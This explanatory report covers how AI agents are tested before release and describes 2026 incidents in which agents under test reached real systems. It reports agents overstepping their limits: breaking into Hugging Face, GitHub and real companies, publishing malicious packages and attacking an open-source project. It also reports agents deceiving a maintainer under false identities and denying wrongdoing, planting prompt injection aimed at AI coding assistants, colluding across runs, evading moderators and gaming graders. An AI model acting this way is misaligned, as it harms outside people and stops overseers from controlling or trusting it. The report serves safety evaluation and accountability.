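# Testing AI agents for unsanctioned real-world actions before release

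## How AI agents are tested before release

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It can read files, run programs and send messages, then act on the results. AI companies, government institutes and a few private organisations test agents before release, mostly to find out what harm an agent could do or help someone else do. Some of these tests check whether an agent keeps to the systems and methods that its task allows. In 2026 some agents under test did not, and their actions reached real companies and people.

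### One run, from instruction to score

Many of these tests are security exercises. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag, usually a string of letters and numbers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier AI models (the most capable at the time), relies heavily on this format because a program can check the result. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to finish.

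Before a model can act, it needs supporting software, called "scaffolding". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists the parts: a set of tools, a procedure for prompting the model, and error handling that helps the model recover when something breaks. Evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. In the cyber tests covered by AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. A sandbox may still have a deliberate opening, such as an internet connection through which the agent can download tools.

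The agent then receives instructions, which state the goal and should also define the scope, meaning the systems, people and methods the agent may touch or use. A capture-the-flag task requires hacking, but only within that scope. The agent works in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and issues a command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the output, and the model reasons again. The loop ends when the agent submits a flag, gives up or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A program compares the submitted flag with the real one and records a success or a failure.

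A single run is weak evidence, since the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens each on its harder tasks. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test skills one at a time. To test a whole attack, evaluators build a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. One of AISI's ranges imitates a corporate network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for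 setting off alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could attack a well-defended network.

Each run also leaves a transcript, the full record of instructions, reasoning, actions and their results. AISI generates thousands of transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text, and its staff analysed 6,390 of them for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Evaluators need this record because a correct flag does not show how the agent obtained it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American government's AI testing centre, found three instances in the centre's logs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution from the internet. In one of them, the model submitted a flag it had taken from a published write-up, which a program that only compares flags counts as a success.

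Many tests have no flag, so someone has to judge the agent's conduct. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries did this in tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two language models and human annotators read each transcript and marked it pass or fail. The annotators had a separate mark for runs in which a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have gone on to behave safely.

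### Who tests, and on what terms

Testing starts with the developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta all have internal safety and security teams, and they increasingly bring in outsiders. One reason is that the pace and commercial pressure of development can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported.

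Among the private evaluators, METR measures how well models can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developers did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that earlier models consistently failed the company's expert-designed challenges and that recent ones do substantially better.

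On the government side, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

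The American centre's independence has come into doubt. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, by early December NIST listed a new draft from the centre for public comment, along with practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

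Most outside testing depends on developers' permission. AISI gets access through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, as Shepparton News reported in August 2026. A US presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Rozen (2026) reported in Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the resulting tests are voluntary and measure hacking capabilities. A month later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and calls on its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means in practice.

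*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. Outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, but cannot inspect its internal workings. The information they receive is limited and often impossible to verify. They also tend to get days when they would want weeks. For example, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

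These gaps make it much harder for evaluators to work out why an agent overstepped, even when they can see what it did. AISI, for example, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of a study of how models reason about breaking a test's rules because it lacked full access to the two models' reasoning. Developers' reasons for limiting access include the risk of leaking trade secrets and the staff time that outside testing takes. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and strict limits on who sees what, could likely handle both problems.

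### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators test an agent's capability, such as whether it can carry out a network attack when told to, and its propensity, which is whether it would do something of that kind unasked. Capability doesn't determine propensity, since a highly capable model may never overstep and a clumsy one may overstep often. AISI tests both. Its SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, while other work examines whether models would sabotage AI safety research and which features of a situation lead them to act against a user's intentions.

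Testing whether an agent can take an unsanctioned action requires a different set-up from testing how readily it does so. In a capability test, evaluators try to find the most the model can do, so they use better prompts, better tools, extra training and larger budgets. One complete success in ten attempts is enough to show that the model can do the task. A propensity test measures how often the behaviour occurs and under which conditions, so evaluators must avoid pushing the model towards it, which would distort the result. One case in ten runs is weak evidence about the rate in other settings.

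Evaluators also remove safeguards when they test capabilities. Developers usually deploy their frontier models with safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or actions. If a filter halts an agent at the third step of a simulated attack, evaluators cannot tell whether the model could have reached the thirtieth. They want to know because filters can be bypassed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. Testing without the filter also gives evaluators a baseline for estimating how much protection it adds. According to NIST, developers frequently supply the American centre with models whose safeguards are weaker than usual or absent.

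This practice makes the agent under test different from the product that the public will use, so its behaviour may not carry over. A classifier that would block a malicious user's attack, for example, might also have blocked an attack that the agent launched on its own initiative. When an agent oversteps in a capability test, the result is evidence about its propensity to overstep, but the test was not designed to measure that.

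### Unsanctioned actions

An unsanctioned action is one that falls outside the agent's scope and that nobody with authority permitted, even if nobody told the agent about the limit. An agent can take one without intending to deceive or harm anyone, because the definition depends only on permission. Several other agent failures look similar.

In misuse, a user makes a harmful request, such as asking an agent to commit fraud, and the agent complies when the safe response would be to refuse. An agent can take an unsanctioned action even when the user's request is ordinary. Seah and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which a file that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send private data or money to a third party. Obeying that instruction is unsanctioned because whoever planted it has no authority over the task, but the agent's error is accepting instructions from an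 outsider.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a route the task was not meant to permit. Every model in that analysis attempted it some of the time. Cheating and unsanctioned actions overlap largely but not completely. NIST uses a broader notion of cheating that includes "grader gaming", where a model exploits a flaw in the automated scoring, and an agent can sometimes do that using only the files and methods it was supposed to use. Conversely, harassing a stranger is unsanctioned but may do nothing for the agent's score, so it need not be cheating. One run at AISI was clearly both cheating and unsanctioned. A configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

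A sandbox escape is a breach of the isolation around the agent. Escaping can be the assigned task, as in SandboxEscapeBench, in which case the escape is sanctioned. An agent can also take unsanctioned actions without escaping, by using a connection that the evaluators left open. AISI specified that this is what happened in its own July 2026 test.

An agent makes a plain error when it tries to do something the task permits and fails. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send information to a named person when several recipients share that name. A careful agent asks which one the user means. An agent that guesses wrong causes a leak, possibly a serious one, but it was trying to do what the user wanted. Telling error from overreach usually requires checking the transcript to see what the agent was trying to do.

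The hardest case is a system that the agent can reach but the instructions never mention. For example, a task might name one server as the target without mentioning a second machine on the same network or the open internet connection. Some use of unmentioned systems must be allowed, since evaluators who open a connection for downloading tools expect the agent to use it for that. AISI's instructions in July 2026 did not prohibit the agents from using the wider internet or manipulating people. The institute explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed such instructions. It also accepted that its design choices had, to some degree, enabled the behaviour.

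When an agent uses a machine that its instructions don't mention, whether the action is unsanctioned depends partly on who owns the machine. Evaluators can permit the use of their own machines, and can fairly blame their instructions for not saying whether the agent could use one. They can't give permission for a machine that belongs to someone else. An agent that downloads a public tool is using a service as its owner intends, but breaking into an account on that service is unsanctioned even if the instructions don't prohibit it, because the owner hasn't consented. However, a break-in that the instructions didn't address is weaker evidence that the model tends to overstep than one that they explicitly prohibited.

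## The UK institute's test of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the test. The test was meant to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August in a public summary and a longer technical report. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* quotes the technical report's judgement that AISI had never seen unprompted deception of this severity aimed at a real person.

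### The set-up

The two ranges were versions of one exercise, "Doing Life". In the older version, the agent started inside the simulated network, while in the newer one it first had to find a way in. According to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a security company's summary of the technical report, an agent could solve either version without using the open internet. Each agent worked in its own virtual machine with standard security-testing tools, and nobody reviewed its actions before they took effect.

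Seven models made 122 runs in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. The other 44 were by five models that the institute did not name, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work.

The institute deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Pignati also reports that giving the agent a fixed set of tools could reveal the intended solution and so distort the measurement. The institute also switched off the developers' safety classifiers, as evaluators often do in capability tests. AISI described these choices as common practice in the field, but added that all its other evaluations already used finer network controls. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about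 AI, was surprised that the institute had not restricted the network at all. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and disabled classifiers.

### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. While attempting the harder range, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting. The search happened to lead to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code and propose changes to each other's work. The agent went on to research two developers. Neither they nor the project had any connection with the institute.

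The agent had also misread some network records as a sign that a machine inside the range regularly checked GitHub. It concluded that the simulated network would install the project's next release, and that malicious code in that release would give it access. It therefore attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others install). The project had nothing to do with the range, so a successful attack would not have helped the agent reach the flag, but it would have exposed the project's actual users to malware.

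Mythos 5 submitted a plausible bug fix that concealed malicious code. It then used a second false identity to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the change and found it safe. Willison reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning in which it planned to delay a comment from the second account so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

An outside user was the first to object. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to Gooding, the outside user ran the suspicious code in an isolated container and warned the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. His test briefly gave the agent control inside the container. Pignati writes that the agent gathered information there and considered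 going further, but decided the container was not its target and moved on without obtaining any credentials.

After the warning, the agent denied wrongdoing, edited its earlier posts and described the malicious code as an accident. It also submitted a new version that was still malicious. The maintainer refused the change and closed the proposal. GitHub's routine hold on contributions from newcomers had helped by slowing the process.

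The agent had meanwhile tried to reach the two developers directly. It sent five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious code, and in the other three the agent urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. The institute could not establish whether anyone opened them. The transfers failed because the maintainer refused the change, but it is unclear whether caution or luck kept the malicious files from running.

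In the same run, the agent also tried to make other AI systems download and run malicious code. It hid instructions in a GitHub bug report where an AI coding assistant would see them but a person reading the page would not, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions addressed three commercial products by name. By his own account, Gooding, the outside user, again hindered the agent by recognising malicious instructions in a related bug report before he tested the code.

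### Accounts and notes left for other agents

Agents in separate runs were supposed to have no contact with each other, but they all had access to the same public internet. One Mythos 5 agent left the access token for its GitHub account, which works like a password, in a public place. Agents in other runs found the token and took over the account. Some took the other agent for a competitor in the same challenge, while others recognised it as another instance of themselves. Pignati reports that one agent wrote ground rules for sharing the account, asking the others not to use up a shared quota, to wait before overwriting a shared file and to post any flags they found for the benefit of "future" agents.

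Accounts differ on how this started. iTnews reports that the agent leaked its credentials deliberately so that other agents could use them. Gooding and Pignati describe the token as part of the agent's attack set-up, which would make the first discovery an accident. The later notes are less ambiguous. AISI describes public messages offering collaboration, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files left behind.

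Nobody stopped this sharing before agents had used it. GitHub eventually suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human. By then the run that had exposed the token had also got its code to execute in at least 53 containers that GitHub uses to check projects for outdated components. Gooding reports no evidence that the code broke out of those containers or compromised GitHub's own systems. This is consistent with AISI's finding that no real-world harm resulted, but the agents' actions did affect systems outside the test.

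GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one run and differed in kind. According to iTnews, the agent registered accounts with six providers of internet-routing services and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. It used the accounts to make attack tools on its own machine reachable from the internet. One tool was built to exploit a known flaw in the range's target, but it failed because it was incompatible with the systems it relied on. The intended target was therefore a simulated machine, and the outsiders affected were companies whose sign-up checks the agent had defeated. Mythos 5 also exposed attack tools through such services in four runs.

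All this ended on the morning of 28 July, when a network alert led the institute to stop every run within about an hour.

### Why the agents overstepped

AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to solve the range. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. They kept looking for ways to reach a difficult goal, and some of those ways involved deception.

The technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, as the legal news service Out-Law noted. Two are the open connection and the missing classifiers. The third is that no monitoring system could block an action before it took effect, and the fourth is that the instructions did not limit how agents could use the internet. The fifth is that the prompt in several runs on the harder range mistakenly declared the intended way into the network out of scope. This left no legitimate way to finish for an agent that believed the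 prompt.

Both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had this faulty prompt, according to Gooding. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The worst run fits that explanation, because an agent that followed the faulty prompt could only give up, report the problem or look for a way in somewhere else.

The faulty prompt cannot explain every case, because some agents overstepped even though their instructions were correct and the task was solvable as intended. How much the mistake contributed is less clear. The two worst runs both had the faulty prompt, which suggests it may have played a part, but runs chosen for how badly they went are weak evidence of a cause. A better test would compare how often the same model oversteps on the same range with the faulty prompt and with the correct one. Comparing the two ranges would not isolate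 the prompt's effect, because the mistake affected the harder range and difficulty alone might produce the same behaviour.

The other four factors applied to the whole evaluation, yet the institute found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of the 122 runs. These factors made the behaviour possible, but they do not explain why one agent attacked a real project while another stayed within the range.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, puts more weight on the instructions. He read the prompt that AISI published and argues that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, like a genie granting a badly worded wish. This fairly describes how GPT-5.6 Sol used the routing services, since its prompt did not say how it could use the internet. It describes the attack on the open-source project less well, because the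 institute had no power to permit that attack. Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, a possibility that Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later examined for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

### How often it happened

The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, so Mythos 5 took the other 17 in the remaining nine runs.

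| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% | 0 |

The intervals show how much chance could have affected these shares. They use the Wilson method, which suits small samples. For each possible true rate, the method calculates the expected number of runs with an unsanctioned action and how much that number would vary by chance. The interval includes the rates for which the observed number is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected one. If Mythos 5's true rate were 35%, for example, the expected number would be 15 out of 43, with a standard deviation of about three. The observed nine is just within range, so the interval includes 35%. It excludes 50% because nine is too far below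 the 21 or 22 runs expected at that rate.

There is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overstep at different rates on this task, even though their intervals overlap slightly. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least as unlikely as nine against one would occur about 2% of the time if both models were equally likely to overstep and every run were independent. The size of the difference remains uncertain.

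The zero for the other five models is only limited evidence that they don't overstep. If the institute divided the 44 runs evenly among them, each model had about nine. A model that oversteps in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of completing nine without incident.

Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned actions in 34 of its 43 runs and a total of 17 in the other nine. The average of 0.4 actions per run is easy to misread as a 40% chance of overstepping in a given run. The total also depends on what the person counting treats as a single action. The five file transfers could count as one action or five, and the code that ran in 53 containers could count as one or 53.

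Counting runs avoids that problem, but it gives the 34.5-hour attack on an open-source project the same weight as a run in which an agent only exposed its tools to the internet. It also ignores how much an agent did in each run, even though a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to overstep. The 122 runs produced 212,840 messages, an average of more than 1,700 each.

One could instead count episodes, meaning connected series of actions with a common purpose. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Counted this way, there were only a few episodes, including the attack on the project and the activity around the shared account. The difference between the models can then be small enough that chance could easily produce it. For instance, the sustained deception of the maintainer happened in one of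 Mythos 5's 43 runs and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Counting episodes is better for judging severity, but counting runs is better for estimating how often a model oversteps.

The intervals and Fisher's test assume that no run affects another, but the shared account broke that assumption. An agent that found a working account and instructions left by another run could overstep more easily than one starting from nothing, so one agent's decision could add several runs to the total. Even a few linked runs could change the estimate. If, hypothetically, three of the nine Mythos 5 runs that overstepped did so only because of such leftovers, setting those three aside would leave six of 40, or 15%, with an interval of 7 to 29%.

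A model may also have used material left behind by another developer's model. In an article on incidents at AISI and the private evaluator Irregular, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub tokens left by another agent. If that happened in AISI's test and the tokens came from Mythos 5, even GPT-5.6 Sol's one run in 35 partly reflects what another company's model left behind.

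## Laboratory tests that reached real systems

AISI had deliberately given its agents an internet connection. When AI companies reviewed their own tests in the summer of 2026, most of the break-ins they reported had happened over a connection left open by mistake. In the most severe case, the agents had broken through to the internet themselves. Tests built by the private evaluator Irregular led to incidents at four developers.

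### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. The prompts told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. The agents ran without safety classifiers, and each worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

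Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it used credentials it had found in the test environment and reached the real internet. It also read a document about a Python package that someone at the fictional company would install from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. No package with that name existed, and the agent decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the company to install it.

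The agent spent most of the run trying to meet PyPI's registration requirements, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package it eventually published was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware, so the attack probably reached no ordinary users. But one company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The run ended when the session timed out, while the agent was preparing another malicious package. Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July, the day before AISI began the test in which the same model attempted another supply-chain attack.

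In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was meant to attack, found the website of a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September summary, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. The target being real did not make it stop in any of the runs.

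Anthropic said in July that these four runs had the most serious impact, but by September it was more worried about Mythos 5's conduct. Opus 4.7 had at least acknowledged that its target was real, whereas Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to call its surroundings simulated.

The third case involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. The agent worked on its assigned target as intended until the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. It then went looking for the missing machine and reached the public internet. It tested whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its own target, which belonged to unrelated organisations, were there for other contestants. It broke into one company's application, downloaded files and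 installed a script for controlling a machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, this was the only one in which the agent stopped because its target was real. But it had already taken more than 450 actions since the break-ins began, and Anthropic's later experiments suggest that it stopped partly by luck.

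The earliest incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The agent was unable to abort its task and then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic did not find the case until August and had assessed it only preliminarily when it published, rating it no more severe than the others. The case suggests that an agent's willingness to give up is little protection if the test gives it no way to do so.

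Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of these incidents as they happened, and the first came half a year before the July review. Anthropic initially made contact with two of the three organisations affected in the cases it found in July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software through a shared internal server that fetched packages from outside. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its public products use.

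OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the shared server asking other agents for it. More agents then began exchanging messages there, although they were meant to work separately. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. An internal team saw some of this activity around that time.

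OpenAI then failed to act on a clearer warning. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents continued until the server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another flaw in the server, regained internet access and rebuilt the message board.

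Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials already exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. The internal research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data.

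The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. Most agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out by cheating. Some had read the benchmark's public code and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a genuine solution. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check.

Mythos 5 had insisted that its surroundings were simulated, but some of OpenAI's agents acknowledged that they were dealing with an outside company. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal of finding the solution. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

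Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It contained the attack and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

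OpenAI discovered its role only after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside its network. Agents there had gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of machines that supported the test sandboxes. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the breach. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had stopped all use of the internal research model.

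### Other websites and public bodies

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. One agent also took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and agents then used it as a base for attacks on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

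Agents in other tests left messages on public websites. A timeline by Willison begins with test edits to one wiki on 11 May. On 24 May, agents started posting collections of links to DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. When the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. A final burst of edits followed in early July. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluation tasks.

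Independent investigators later found more than ten further sites that agents had used in the same way. A Fortune (2026) article describes nearly 30 edits by agents to a chemistry wiki set up by a schoolteacher. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, the test restricted the agents from posting on the web. The agents got around this limit, though not in a way that amounted to hacking, and the sites' operators had to deal with the resulting posts and edits.

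In September, Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's review had found that agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the commission's credentials, seen non-public information or changed anything.

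The research laboratory Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no impact on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity directed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites of five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Some of the reported activity also only involved reading public pages, so the reports don't establish that OpenAI's agents overstepped at every agency named.

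TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI stresses that a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the notices cover categories ranging from bypassed access controls to what OpenAI calls "agent spam", unwanted posts that someone may have to clean up. The company also found that some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. It still considers the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case.

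### Irregular's tests at four developers

Anthropic was one of several developers whose models attacked real targets in Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario that led to the Opus 4.7 incident. Irregular designed the scenario to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company take data from a live database. Engineers invented the company's name and believed nobody was using it, but their check missed a little-known real domain.

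The instructions gave the agent that name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs, the agents stayed inside the simulation. In a few, usually after hundreds of steps, they targeted the real domain. That domain lacked several common protections, and Irregular says most leading models could easily exploit it.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a basic flaw in a real website during the same kind of test, run by Irregular. The site's domain matched the name of the test's fictional target. The model, which had been told that it had no internet access, then found credentials for the site and used them. In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that the GitHub token GPT-5.6 Sol reused in AISI's test had come from another laboratory's agent.

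Meta blamed its own incident on Irregular's configuration. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said one of its models had accidentally received internet access and exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Irregular replied that this was the same environment problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped a sandbox.

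Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the model repeatedly guessed passwords in one run until it got in, and in two others it used login credentials it had found in public code repositories. Google said that Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of the test and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google learned of the break-ins only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

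Google does not regard the episode as misalignment, the term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. Gemini was right to stop, and on this account it did less harm than Opus 4.7. However, in July Anthropic had also described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it revised that judgement in September after studying the transcripts more closely. Google's conclusion might hold up under the same scrutiny, but a model's apparent belief that a target is simulated doesn't settle whether its behaviour was misaligned.

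Irregular maintains that the disclosures after 30 July all concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. Several developers' models attacked the same domain, so one company may appear in the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Adding up the victims in each disclosure would probably count that company more than once.

The shared problem in Irregular's tests was the unintended internet connection. A single badly chosen name cannot explain every incident, because the three that Anthropic described in July each had a different fictional scenario, and neither the malicious Python package nor the scan of 9,000 targets began with a mistaken company name.

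Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but its higher rate does not mean that agents were safer in the companies' tests. AISI counted lesser actions as well as break-ins, and all its runs used the same difficult exercise with an open connection. Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed in which the model could have obtained internet access, and many of those runs may have given the agent little reason to look outside the test environment.

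### How the cases compare

AISI's test was connected to real systems on purpose and Irregular's by accident, while OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to reach Hugging Face. The agents on wikis and other websites are harder to classify. OpenAI said that some models had used internet access "in unintended ways" and that others, in retrospect, had lacked the right restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

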